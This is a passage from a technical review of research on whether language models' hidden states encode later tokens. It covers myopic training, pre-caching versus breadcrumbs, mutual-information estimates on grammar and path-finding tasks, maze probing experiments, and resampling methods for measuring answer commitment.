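At longer horizons in the story experiment, the text baselines sometimes beat the hidden state. The better baseline led by 0.043 at six events ahead in Gemma, with a 95% interval that excluded zero, and by 0.057 at five events ahead in Mistral. The hidden states may still have contained information about those events.

The injectivity result implies that each hidden state still almost certainly identifies the text before it. The text baseline can therefore outperform the hidden state only because it makes the information easier for a linear probe to extract.

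A probe on the hidden state at one position can miss information that the model's complete state still contains. Suppose the second paragraph of a story mentions that a character's sister is due to arrive at the end of the week. An embedding of the whole story is designed to summarize such content, while the hidden state at the end of a later event mainly helps produce the next words. That hidden state does not have to include the sister's arrival in an easily readable form, because the model can look up the earlier paragraph through its key-value cache when the arrival becomes relevant.

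The two predictors also differ in computing power. An embedding model is a large neural network that processes every word of the story before the linear probe is applied to its output. The term "text-only" describes the baseline's input, not how much it can compute. With only 300 training stories per model, sampling noise and overfitting can also favor one set of vectors over another.

Where the hidden state predicts later output better than the text does, a stronger text-based predictor could also close the gap. Jung and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the embeddings and linear probes they tested.

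When a probe on a hidden state predicts later output less accurately than a text baseline, researchers can learn more about why by changing the probe. If a probe that reads several positions or layers matches the baseline, the information was present but spread out. If a more flexible probe on the same vector matches it, the vector held the information in a form that a linear probe could not use. Conditional probing, which tests whether adding the state to the text features improves prediction, can reveal a contribution from the state even where the state alone scores lower. None of the published comparisons at longer story horizons include these tests, so they show how accessible the information was to one kind of probe but don't establish how much of it the states contain.

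## Training experiments: preparation for later tokens or by-product

A hidden state may predict later output because training shaped it for that purpose, or because information useful for predicting the next token also happens to be useful for predicting later ones. A probe can give the same score in both cases, so to distinguish them, researchers have changed how models are trained.

Wu, Morris and Levine named the two accounts in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). In *pre-caching*, the model computes something now because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes what helps with the next token, and later positions reuse the results.

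An example in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an earlier forum post, illustrates pre-caching. After "The Eiffel Tower", the next word is probably "is", and the tower's location barely helps predict it. Models still retrieve the location at that point, before they need it. The topic of a story, by contrast, helps predict both the next word and much later ones, so encoding it could be a breadcrumb.

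### Myopic training

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss at every position in a text. The loss at one position also depends on earlier hidden states, because the attention mechanism reads them. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. The weights are the same everywhere, but we can calculate separately how their use at each position affects the loss. The gradient, which determines the adjustment, then splits into two sums:

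$$\nabla L=\sum_i\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_i\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The first sum improves each position's own prediction. Only the second rewards pre-caching, because it changes the computation at each position to improve later predictions.

*Myopic training* deletes the second sum. Later positions can still use earlier hidden states, and the model still learns how to use them, but the losses at later positions no longer influence how it computes those states. The *myopia gap* is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss an ordinary model can reach. Researchers estimate it by training one model of each kind on the same data and subtracting the losses.

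### Tasks that require preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which pre-caching should be necessary. At each position $n$, the model reads a random number $x_n$ and a switch that is on with probability $p$. When the switch is off, the correct output is $x_n$. When it is on, the correct output is

$$y_n=\sin(10x_{n-1})+\sin(10x_{n-2})+\dots+\sin(10x_{n-10}).$$

The sine of the current number never affects the current output, but it may affect the output at any of the next ten positions. A two-layer model can compute one sine per position in its first layer and add up ten of them in its second. Without this preparation, the second layer would have to compute all ten sines at once.

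Ordinary models reached a loss (divided by $p$) of 0.003 to 0.096, depending on $p$, while myopic models reached 0.97 to 1.26. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26. Linear probes also recovered the current sine, $\sin(10x_n)$, from the first-layer states of the ordinary models. The probes could not have computed it from $x_n$, because the two are almost uncorrelated. Ordinary models learned to pre-cache even at $p=0.01$, where about 90% of the sines never affect any output.

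The gap was also large when models multiplied a four-digit number by an eight-digit one. An ordinary model with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture was right 99% of the time, while a myopic one was right 26% of the time.

### The gap in natural text

Wu and colleagues then trained the same architecture on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 nats |
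| Myopic | 3.40 nats |
| Sees only the current token | 5.33 nats |
| Trained only for the next token, but reads the ordinary model's past states | 3.26 nats |

The myopia gap is 0.12 nats. Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model retains 1.93 nats of that reduction, or 94%. Breadcrumbs therefore provide most of the benefit of context at this model size. The myopic model was slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where few earlier tokens are available, and worse later.

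To test larger models, Wu and colleagues continued training eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upward, but they published the losses only as a graph. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes the same trend in informal experiments with models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Myopia reduced performance minimally in the smallest model and more in larger ones, but the post gives no figures and warns against treating the result as strong evidence.

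The Pythia trend could partly reflect the training setup. Both versions of each model started from an ordinary checkpoint, so the myopic version had to unlearn any pre-caching, and the gap includes any extra loss from not fully adjusting. The largest model also received eight times as many updates as the smallest ones because it used smaller batches. One of the researchers argued, in a reply quoted in *Distillation of Do language models plan for future tokens* (2024), that equal training time could only disadvantage the myopic model. That strengthens the case that the gap in GPT-2 is small but makes the larger gaps harder to interpret.

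The gap between ordinary and myopic training also depends on more than model size. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny four-layer models on children's stories. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap of 0.76 nats is more than six times the gap in the much larger GPT-2 model. The tiny models had only 1,000 training steps, compared with about 9,000 for GPT-2, so the myopic ones may simply have learned more slowly.

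### Why a small gap is hard to interpret

The gap is the net result of two opposing effects. A myopic model can devote all its capacity to the next token, which improves the current prediction but leaves worse states for later positions. If the first effect lowers loss by 0.50 nats per token and the second raises it by 0.55, the gap is only 0.05, even though the ordinary model gives up a lot of current accuracy to improve later predictions.

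The last row of the GPT-2 table gives a test of this. A model that reads the ordinary model's past states, but isn't itself trained to prepare for later positions, has a loss only 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's. Any preparation for later positions therefore seems to worsen the ordinary model's immediate predictions very little.

But the sacrifice can be small even when a model pre-caches a lot, because a model with spare capacity can prepare for later tokens and still predict the current one almost as well. In the sine task, the model fails without pre-caching. Yet an ordinary model's loss can be as low as 0.003, so ignoring later tokens could reduce its loss on the current one by at most 0.003.

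The gap is also an average over all tokens, so preparation that lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in a hundred, such as a rhyme, adds only 0.02 nats. The experiments on natural text used passages of 64 tokens, so they could not detect preparation over longer distances.

### Tracing a feature to the training signal

The myopia gap describes a whole model. Rofin and colleagues asked instead why a particular feature develops, where a feature is a direction $w$ in the hidden state $r$ at one layer and position. They divided the training signal into three parts:

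- The *direct* part passes through that hidden state and improves the prediction of the next token.
- The *pre-cached* part passes through it and improves later predictions.
- The *shared* part does not pass through it at all. It can still affect the feature, because the model uses the same weights at every position.

To measure each part's influence, they trained a model and fitted a probe to find $w$. They then repeated the training run exactly, with the same starting weights and order of data. At each step, they calculated how much each part of the update reduced the mismatch between the current weights $\theta$ and the final weights $\theta^*$,

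$$R=\tfrac12\big(w\cdot r_\theta-w\cdot r_{\theta^*}\big)^2,$$

and added up these contributions over the whole run.

They applied this to a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are currently legal, but probes can still partly recover who occupies them. For these squares, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74), while the pre-cached influence (0.55 to 3.05) and the shared influence (2.93 to 9.91) were both positive.

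The shared part complicates the choice between pre-caching and breadcrumbs. A feature can be useless for predicting the next token at one position and still appear there because it helps predict the next token at other positions. Myopic training does not prevent this, so a small myopia gap does not imply that every feature helps predict the next token wherever it appears.

In the models trained on stories, grammatical features such as parts of speech developed mainly through the direct part, and probes recovered them about as well from myopic models as from ordinary ones. The models' encoding of a passage's position in the story depended more on pre-caching in the middle layers.

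### Pre-cached features and lookahead in Gemma 2

Repeating the training of a large model would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation for Gemma 2 2B. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many features of which only a few are active at a time. They switched off each feature at a token where it was highly active and measured how much the model's predictions changed over a ten-token window:

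$$Q=\frac{\text{total change in the later predictions}}{\text{change in the next-token prediction}}.$$

A high $Q$ indicates that a feature is mainly pre-cached, and a low $Q$ indicates that it is mainly direct. Among 14,565 features, $Q$ ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were especially common at both extremes.

Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead from one hidden state, much as in *Future Lens*. For each feature, they measured how close its direction was to the directions a map relied on most. This closeness correlated negatively with $Q$ at every distance, so the pre-cached features contributed less to lookahead than the direct ones. They call this strong evidence that lookahead comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

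The sine task shows why this conclusion doesn't follow. With the switch always on, $y_{n+1}$ contains nine of the ten sines in $y_n$, plus the newly computed $\sin(10x_n)$. The current output $y_n$ therefore explains 81% of the variance in the next output, while the new sine explains only 10%. The current output remains the better predictor up to six steps ahead.

In that task, as in Gemma 2, the direct feature $y_n$ contributes more to lookahead than the pre-cached feature $\sin(10x_n)$. Yet the myopic model does no better than always outputting zero. The direct feature is a sum of sines that the model pre-cached at earlier positions, so a negative correlation can arise even when the model's predictions depend entirely on pre-caching.

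Because $Q$ is a ratio, it can be high for a feature with little effect on later output. A feature that changes the next prediction by 0.01 nats and later ones by 0.1 has a $Q$ of 10. One that changes them by 1 and 0.5 nats has a $Q$ of only 0.5, but its later effect is five times as large. $Q$ also leaves out the shared part, and it describes the finished model, not the training that produced it. The closeness measure covers only information that a linear map can use to identify a token at a fixed distance. For example, a feature that encodes being inside a function definition may constrain the next fifty tokens without identifying the third.

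The result supports the narrower claim that pre-caching and linear lookahead are different. To test the breadcrumbs account, researchers would have to train a myopic version of the model and measure how much lookahead remained.

### What this means for a lookahead score

The amount of lookahead alone is not enough to tell whether a model prepares for later tokens or encodes information about them as a by-product of predicting the next one. A myopic model trained on the two-state chain could show all of the chain's lookahead, because it needs only the current symbol to predict the next one. The part due to pre-caching would be how much more usable information about later tokens an ordinary model has than a myopic model trained on the same text. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Rofin and colleagues report this comparison for later tokens in natural text.

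A pre-cached feature need not represent any later output, so even if pre-caching accounted for all of the lookahead, this would not establish latent planning. In another task from Rofin and colleagues, a model reads random tokens and must then output the one that most often followed "A". To do this, it has to record at each position whether the previous token was "A". Ordinary models were right 99% of the time and myopic ones 76%, so the task requires pre-caching, but the pre-cached feature represents only whether the previous token was "A".

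Conversely, a breadcrumb can be part of a plan. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that predicting a good chess move may require working out the opponent's replies. Doing this helps even a myopic model, because it improves the next prediction. Similarly, an author who has a rhyme in mind chooses earlier words to fit it, so a model that represents the rhyme can predict those words better. Rofin and colleagues therefore draw a false contrast between breadcrumbs and planning.

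### How far the results carry over to current models

All of these experiments used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. The trend in the myopia gap suggests that pre-caching matters more in larger models, but newer evidence on the conflict between preparing for later tokens and predicting the next one is less clear.

In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) added an extra position after every token. The model predicts the next token at the extra position, which leaves the original one free to prepare for later tokens. This lowered the loss at all five model sizes, by 0.042 nats at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 nats at 1.7 billion.

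Monea and colleagues also trained a control with the same extra positions but no separation of the two jobs. Compared with this control, separation lowered the loss by 0.019 to 0.021 nats at every size. The growth with scale therefore came from the extra computation, and the conflict between the two jobs raised the loss by about as much in the smallest model as in the largest. Pre-caching could still grow with scale without raising the loss more.

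Changes in training are a bigger obstacle than size. Some models, including some that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained, learn to predict several tokens at once, which directly rewards information about later tokens. Training on fixed text does not reward a model for choosing words that make later ones easier to predict, because its predictions do not affect what comes next. Reinforcement learning changes the training signal further, because the model learns from its own reasoning, as a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes about OpenAI's o1, and each word it writes becomes input for later steps.

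Rewarding a model for a correct final answer raises the probability of the words that led to it, including words that were useful only because they helped later steps. Myopic training would not remove this incentive, because it blocks only the training signal that flows back through attention, while the reward applies directly to the choice of each word. For a model trained with such rewards, a small myopia gap would therefore no longer be evidence that the model computes mainly what the next token requires.

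## Constructed tasks: measuring information about steps and alternatives

In artificial tasks, unlike in natural text, researchers can list the continuations that a model might have written instead of the one it wrote, because they set the rules, the correct answers and the possible errors. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used such tasks to estimate what a model's state before it starts answering reveals about each later step and about correct answers that the model does not give.

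### From hidden states to codes

Their method relates two large objects. The *prefix state* contains the hidden states at every position of the prompt, in every layer except the last. In their grammar task it averaged 135,168 numbers. The *decision state* is the last-layer hidden state from which the model computes the probabilities for one output token, and it has 768 numbers. The method has five steps:

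1. Train a vector-quantized autoencoder on prefix states. Its encoder turns a prefix state into a short vector and replaces that vector with the closest of 256 learned reference vectors. Its decoder tries to reconstruct the original state from the reference vector alone. The number of the reference vector is the state's code.
2. Train another autoencoder, with 64 reference vectors, on decision states.
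3. Run the language model on many prompts and count how often each pair of codes occurs.
4. Compute the plug-in estimate of mutual information from these counts, separately for each output position.
5. Divide every estimate by the largest one in the same experiment.

To test the method, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues drew a number $A$ from 1 to 1,024 and a second number $B$ that equaled $A$ with probability $p$ and was otherwise a random different number. They matched each value of $A$ to a prefix state from a real model and each value of $B$ to a last-layer hidden state. In harder versions, they matched each number to 16 different states, taken either from prompts that differed in one token or from unrelated prompts. The estimate rose with $p$, as the true information does, for every number of codes they tried, and using more codes brought it closer to the true value.

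The correct ordering is weak evidence because any fixed assignment of states to codes, even a random one, would produce it. Lowering $p$ toward 1/1,024 mixes the joint distribution of the two codes with the distribution they would have if independent, which cannot raise their mutual information. The closer match with more codes is more informative, but it could result simply from the codes distinguishing more states.

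### Horizons in a grammar and in path-finding

In the grammar task, the model continued sentences made of artificial symbols. The prefix code carried the most information about the first decision state, and this amount had dropped to about a fifth by ten tokens later. A larger model, with over 300 million parameters, showed the same rapid decline. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret the decline as a short planning horizon.

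In the path-finding tasks, the prompt lists the connections of a graph in random order, and the model must write a route from node 1 to node 2. The other nodes have random labels from 3 to 28. Each graph has two correct routes, one or two decoy routes that start at node 1 but end elsewhere, and some short side branches. A correct route has two intermediate nodes in the short version and four in the long one. In the short version, the prefix code carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. In the long version, the amount of information stayed comparatively high along the route. Because the information did not decline steadily in these tasks, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models may work backward from the goal.

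None of these measurements has a text-only baseline, and the path-finding result shows why one is needed. The graph generator never attaches side branches to the goal, node 2, so exactly two connections in the prompt contain it. These link the goal to the last intermediate node of each correct route. Looking only at those two connections would reduce the 26 possible labels for the last node to two, which removes 3.7 of the 4.7 bits of uncertainty, assuming the model takes either route equally often. In the short version, node 1 has at least four neighbors, so looking only at its connections would leave at least 2 bits of uncertainty about the first intermediate node and remove at most 2.7. We would therefore expect the model's state to contain more information about the second intermediate node than about the first even if it encoded only which labels appear next to the goal.

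The decline in the grammar task could be a property of the grammar, just as the information in the two-state chain declines with distance for any predictor. Two features of the measurement may also add to the decline or hide it. One is that the model computes the first decision state from the prefix alone, while later decision states also depend on the tokens it has written since. The other is that prompt lengths varied from 8 to 24 tokens. The length fixes the positions of both states, so if both codes reflect position, they share information unrelated to later words. Comparing only prompts of equal length would remove this positional information.

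Normalization makes comparisons between tasks unreliable. Suppose the prefix code carried 2 bits about the first decision state in the grammar task and 0.4 bits ten tokens later, but 0.3 bits about every step in path-finding. The normalized curve would fall from 1 to 0.2 in the grammar task and stay at 1 in path-finding, although the grammar code carried more information at every distance. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that their values are meaningful only within one experiment, but they conclude that the horizon depends on the task by comparing the shapes of curves from different experiments.

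### Information about the route not taken

A model that compares several routes before it answers should have some information about the correct route it does not write. To test this, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues took the graphs that a model solved correctly and estimated how much information the prefix code carried about the other correct route and about a decoy. They report the first amount divided by the second:

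| Task and training | Alternative route ÷ decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Short, next-token | 7.60 ± 0.78 | 92% |
| Short, multi-token | 6.29 ± 0.17 | 88% |
| Long, next-token | 1.45 ± 0.01 | 60% |
| Long, multi-token | 1.82 ± 0.27 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the prefix code distinguishes correct routes from decoys even when the model does not take them. The routes in a graph share no intermediate nodes, so overlap between them cannot explain this.

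The drop from 7.60 to 1.45 may have little to do with the length of the route, because the two versions used different calculations. For short routes, a third autoencoder gave each complete route one of 512 codes. For long routes, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues estimated the information about each node separately and took the average, which cannot reflect combinations of nodes as a code for a complete route can. The ratio also doesn't show how much information there was, since it would be 7.6 for 3.8 bits against 0.5 and for 0.038 bits against 0.005.

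A ratio above 1 also does not show that the model considered the alternative route. The last node of the alternative route appears next to the goal in the prompt, but no node of a decoy route does. A state that encodes the goal's neighbors would therefore carry more information about the alternative than about the decoy, even if the model traced neither route.

### Do codes avoid the problems of probes?

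Ustaomeroglu and colleagues present their method as free from the confounding that learned probes cause. It does avoid one source of confounding, because the encoder cannot memorize the relationship that the researchers want to measure. The autoencoders learn only to reconstruct hidden states, without information about which prefix state goes with which later state.

The counting step, however, is itself a small probe. It amounts to fitting a lookup table that predicts the decision code $b$ from the prefix code $a$, and the plug-in estimate over $N$ samples is

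$$\hat I=\hat H(b)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log_2\hat p(b_i\mid a_i).$$

The last term is the table's average loss on the same data that was used to fill it in. Like any other probe, a table with $256\times64$ entries can memorize chance patterns, so counting has an upward bias. With enough samples the bias hardly matters, but that is also true of ordinary probes.

The encoder is also learned, and training it to minimize reconstruction error favors preserving whatever varies most in the hidden states. A direction that contains the next turning but accounts for 0.1% of the variation would barely affect the error, so training would do little to preserve it. In the short path-finding task, the autoencoder replaced an average of 591,360 numbers with one of 256 codes, and the reconstruction error was 75% as large as the state itself.

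By the data-processing inequality, the codes cannot share more information than the states they summarize. Apart from estimation error, a high estimate is evidence that the states share information, but a low one may result from the compression. The estimate also falls if decision states vary less at a later step, or if the 64 codes describe them less well, even when the prefix state determines that step just as fully. Reporting the entropy of the decision code with each estimate would reveal when lower variation is a problem.

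For comparison, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained two-layer probes on the grammar task. Given the whole prefix state, the probes clearly beat chance only for the next token. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of probes with very large inputs, which is plausible. Another possibility is that the information the codes share at longer distances is not about which token comes next. A probe that predicted later tokens from the prefix code would help decide between these explanations, because its input would have only 256 possible values.

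### Two formulas that need correcting

An appendix to the paper gives the bias of the plug-in estimate as $-(K_X-1)(K_Y-1)/(2N\ln2)$ bits and corrects for it by adding the same amount. The sign is wrong because the plug-in estimate is biased upward, as in Bâ's formula, so the correction must be subtracted. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) also describes the original correction, by Panzeri and Treves, as a subtraction.

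Adding the correction doubles the error instead of removing it. With 256 and 64 codes and 100,000 samples, the error would grow from 0.116 to 0.232 bits. If the true information fell from 1 bit to 0.2 bits over ten tokens, the normalized curve would end at 0.35 instead of 0.20, or at 0.22 with a million samples. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues describe their samples as very large relative to the number of codes. They mostly report uncorrected estimates, and another estimator designed to limit the worst-case error gave essentially the same values. The wrong sign is therefore unlikely to have changed their results.

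The other mistake does affect a conclusion. It concerns a model with eight layers trained on web text, for which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided the prompt into blocks of 16 positions. The most recent block carried the most information about the next decision state. They then asked how much of this came from the block's last position. Write $L$ for the last position, $E$ for the 15 earlier ones and $D$ for the decision state. The chain rule of mutual information gives what the earlier positions add to the last one:

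$$I(E;D\mid L)=I(E,L;D)-I(L;D).$$

The paper subtracts $I(E;D)$ instead of $I(L;D)$, which gives $I(L;D\mid E)$, the information the last position adds to the earlier ones. The result was about 0.3 on the normalized scale, much lower than the value for the whole block. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues concluded that most of the information comes from the last position and that the earlier positions add little.

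An extreme case shows that this does not follow. Suppose the earlier positions completely determined the decision state and the last position carried no information about it. The two terms in the paper's formula would be equal, giving a result of 0, which under the paper's interpretation would mean that all the information came from the last position. A low value actually means that most of the block's information is available without the last position. The last position might still contain the same information, so the paper's conclusion could be true, but this calculation does not support it.

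Even as an estimate of $I(L;D\mid E)$, the figure is rough. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used the whole block's information about the following decision state instead of measuring $I(E;D)$, assuming that shifting everything by one token makes little difference. The chain rule also requires the whole block's code to be equivalent to the codes of its two parts taken together, but a single code for 16 positions is not equivalent to them. The finding that recent blocks carry more information than distant ones does not depend on this formula.

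### Training on several tokens at once

Each model in the table above had a counterpart trained with a different objective. Next-token training rewards a model only for predicting the next token, while multi-token training adds output heads that predict later tokens from the same position. The multi-token model's information declined slightly more slowly in the grammar task and was slightly more even along the longer routes. The ratios for alternative routes moved in opposite directions in the two path-finding tasks. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues find no consistent difference between the two kinds of training.

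The models' samples also differ, which complicates the comparison. Each model's ratio covers only the graphs it solved. In the long version, the multi-token model solved 85% of the graphs and the other model solved 60%, so the multi-token model's ratio includes graphs that were too difficult for the other model. Comparing the models only on graphs that both solved would avoid this.

In other experiments, the training objective had a large effect on what models could learn. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models on graphs with two routes from a start node, only one of which reached the goal. Models trained to predict two tokens at once reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 examples, while models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50%, the same as guessing, however much data they used. At test time, all models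 generated one token at a time.

Next-token training fails here because the model can learn a shortcut. During training, the model is given the correct route up to the token it has to predict. After the first step, each node has only one onward connection, so the model can follow it without using the goal. The shortcut doesn't help with the first step, which is the only one that requires a choice.

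Huang and colleagues removed the shortcut with graphs that branch at every step. Next-token models then improved with more data, but multi-token models remained better in most settings, so avoiding the shortcut is not the only benefit. The size of the benefit varied widely between two further tasks. Countdown asks for a calculation that reaches a target number, and 3-SAT asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula:

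| Task | Next token only | Two tokens | Seven tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3% | 60.4% | 64.9% |
| 3-SAT | 10.4% | 28.2% | 87.5% |

To find a mechanism, Huang and colleagues analyzed a simplified two-layer transformer on routes of three nodes. The additional head has to predict the goal, which the prompt already contains, so it gives the first layer a clear signal to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the node that leads there. They proved that training produces this backward procedure in the simplified model. They also observed similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer, but not in their small next-token model.

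By contrast, both kinds of model in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' experiments had more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. If a similar backward procedure produced that pattern, their next-token model must have learned that procedure too. This is possible, because the model was trained on 16 million examples and solved 92% of the short graphs. But the two connections at the goal would also explain why the pattern appears with both kinds of training.

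The accuracy results and the information estimates are compatible, because multi-token training can help a model discover a procedure without increasing the share of information that survives in a coarse code. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) starts from the idea that ordinary models may already have a great deal of information about later tokens. It trained small additions to existing models so that they could propose several tokens at once without changing how they predict the next one. It measured the usable information by speculative decoding, in which the original model checks the proposed tokens and keeps those it accepts. As with a probe, some of the success may come from what the additions learned in training.

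### Decoding a path the model rejects

The codes did not show whether a model represents an alternative or only the parts of the prompt that identify it. In *Before the Choice*, Sion tried to distinguish these possibilities with mazes in which Gemma-4-31B-it chose between two actions, A and B. Each action leads along a separate branch to a reward. The model answers with one letter, so the rejected branch never appears in its output.

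Sion first planned to decode where the rejected branch ends, but in all 300 pilot mazes this was the place with the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by finding the smallest number. The new target was the second place on the rejected branch, out of six candidates. The test used pairs of mazes in which that branch differed but the best choice stayed the same, and the probe had to be right in both.

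Sion fixed the probe, the baselines and the criterion for success in advance and opened the test data once. To succeed, the probe had to beat all four baselines. On 293 pairs, it scored 0.020, compared with 0.028 for random guessing and 0.195 for the baseline that used text features and the model's choice. The probe beat only one baseline, which scored 0.000.

Later analysis showed that the probe was inadequate for the task. The probe compared the hidden state before the answer with a fixed vector for each candidate's label, and it could not reliably identify even the first place on the *chosen* branch, which the prompt names explicitly. Simple linear probes did recover the model's choice from the same hidden states, with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00.

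Sion therefore replaced the fixed vectors with the model's hidden states at the points where it reads the labels. On the development data, the new probe identified the second place on the rejected branch in both mazes of a pair with accuracy up to 0.688. However, the second step has only two places, one on each branch, so the probe could have done this by identifying the chosen place and ruling it out. A control that predicted the chosen place and then named the other scored higher, at 0.818.

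Because this target can be worked out by elimination, it is unsuitable however accurate the probe is, and more data cannot help. The path-finding experiment of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues has the same weakness. The goal has two neighbors, so anyone who knows both and which one the model's route uses can name the last node before the goal on the alternative route.

### Matched worlds and the 0.5 bound

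Sion redesigned the mazes so that elimination would no longer work. The rejected branch now forks into two continuations of equal length, X and Y. In one maze, X leads to a reward and Y to a dead end, and in a matched maze these outcomes are swapped. Both mazes have the same best choice, text for the chosen branch, candidate labels and label counts. The probe has to identify which continuation leads to the reward.

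The order of the rules in the prompt is another control. In the "late" version, the model reads the labels X and Y before it reaches the first rule that differs between the mazes. Hidden states depend only on earlier text, so the states at these labels must be identical in both mazes, and Sion confirmed that they matched bit for bit in 1,000 pairs.

A short proof shows what this excludes. Consider any decoder that receives only the model's choice, the candidate labels and the hidden states at those labels. It gets exactly the same input in both mazes, so it names X with the same probability $q$ in both. It is right with probability $q$ where X is correct and at most $1-q$ where Y is correct. Its average accuracy is therefore at most

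$$\frac{q+(1-q)}2=0.5.$$

A probe that also reads the hidden state just before the answer can score above 0.5, because the model computes that state after reading the rules that differ. A score reliably above 0.5 would therefore show that this state adds information about the rejected branch, but the model could have derived that information from the rules without simulating the branch step by step.

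Sion also corrected the statistical test before collecting the data. The original plan was to count the pairs in which both answers were right and compare their share with 0.25, the value for two independent guesses. But a probe without relevant information might still give opposite answers in the two mazes. Because the correct answers are also opposite, such a probe is either right twice or wrong twice, and it is right twice on half of all pairs. In simulations of this case, the planned test gave a false positive every time. Sion replaced it with a test that compares the average accuracy per maze with 0.5 and treats all variants of one maze as a single unit. Its simulated false-positive rate was between 2.2% and 2.5%.

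The first run was inconclusive because the probe failed a sensitivity check. It identified the first place on the chosen branch, out of twelve candidates, with an accuracy of 0.399, below the 0.80 Sion had required. With more training mazes and a layer selected by this check alone, accuracy rose to 0.886 on new mazes. The probe identified the rewarded continuation of the chosen branch with an accuracy of 0.756. For the rejected branch in the late version, its accuracy was 0.521 ($p=0.18$), which is not distinguishable from guessing.

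### Why 0.521 does not show absence

The prompt determines which continuation leads to the reward, so, by the injectivity result, the state before the answer almost certainly does too. The score of 0.521 can only mean that this probe could extract little or none of that information.

The amount of information is small, but exactly how small is uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0.480 to 0.557. If errors are equally common in both directions, an accuracy of 0.557 corresponds to about 0.009 bits of information about a target with 1 bit of entropy. A small effect would be hard to confirm. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 groups of mazes would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02, and did not run it.

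The sensitivity checks show that the probe works for places and continuations on the chosen branch, but it could still miss information about the rejected branch, which the model might hold in another form, in another layer or at other positions. One reason for caution is Sion's "early" version, where the rules that differ come before the labels. In that version, the same kind of probe identified the rejected branch's rewarded continuation with 0.703 accuracy. Decoders without access to the state before the answer reached at most 0.517, so there was readable information about the rejected branch, apparently in the combination of that state and the states at the labels. Sion made this comparison only after seeing the result, and the decoders may not have been as strong as possible.

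The two branches may also differ in importance to the decision. A model could find the largest reward and trace the rules backward to A or B without working out how the rejected branch continues. In that case, even if the model truly lacked information about the rejected branch, we could infer little about tasks in which a model must examine both options. Sion found signs that the chosen branch is easier to decode, including an accuracy of 0.712 in a comparable late version, but that figure comes from only 26 groups of mazes selected after the fact.

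Matched worlds could also improve the path-finding experiment. Researchers could swap the last connections of the alternative route and a decoy, so that the decoy reaches the goal and the original alternative no longer does, without changing the route the model writes. If the prefix code then contained information about the new alternative instead of the old one, the code would have to reflect which route reaches the goal, not a fixed feature of the labels. A text-only baseline would still be necessary because the prompt includes the swapped connections.

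## Output-probability measurements: when a model commits to an answer

Researchers can use a model's output probabilities to measure when it commits to an answer. At each point in a response, they estimate how probable each final answer is, then look for the point after which one answer remains the most probable. A probe on hidden states can miss an answer the model is already likely to give, or find one it is not likely to give, and this method avoids both errors.

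### Free completions and forced answers

One method is to stop a run after some token, sample many completions from there, and count the final answers. Suppose the answers to a yes-or-no question split as follows:

| Tokens written | Sampled answers, yes/no | Remaining entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/50 | 1 bit |
| 20 | 80/20 | 0.722 bits |
| 40 | 99/1 | 0.081 bits |

The entropy can also rise within a run, for instance after the model flags an arithmetic mistake, but large reversals become rare. A run at 80/20 has at most a 40% chance of ever returning to 50/50, because half of the runs that return would end in "no", and only 20% of all runs from 80/20 end that way. At 99/1, the limit is 2%.

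*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) resampled at each token in this way and searched for abrupt changes in the answer distribution. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) measured how many samples the method needs. With 1,000 samples per point, the distribution changed smoothly except at a few forks, where a single token sometimes shifted it sharply. With 20 samples, forks were hard to tell from noise, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. Small samples can also make a model look more committed than it is. If the true split between two answers is 99/1, 20 samples will all agree 82% of the time, and the estimated entropy will then be zero.

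Resampling takes a lot of compute. Bigelow and colleagues generated 1.77 billion tokens to analyze 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, or almost 9 million tokens per question and model. Pooling samples from neighboring positions between forks can avoid much of this sampling, because it made 30 samples per point about as accurate as 100. Around the largest forks, however, pooling was slightly less accurate than using the raw counts.

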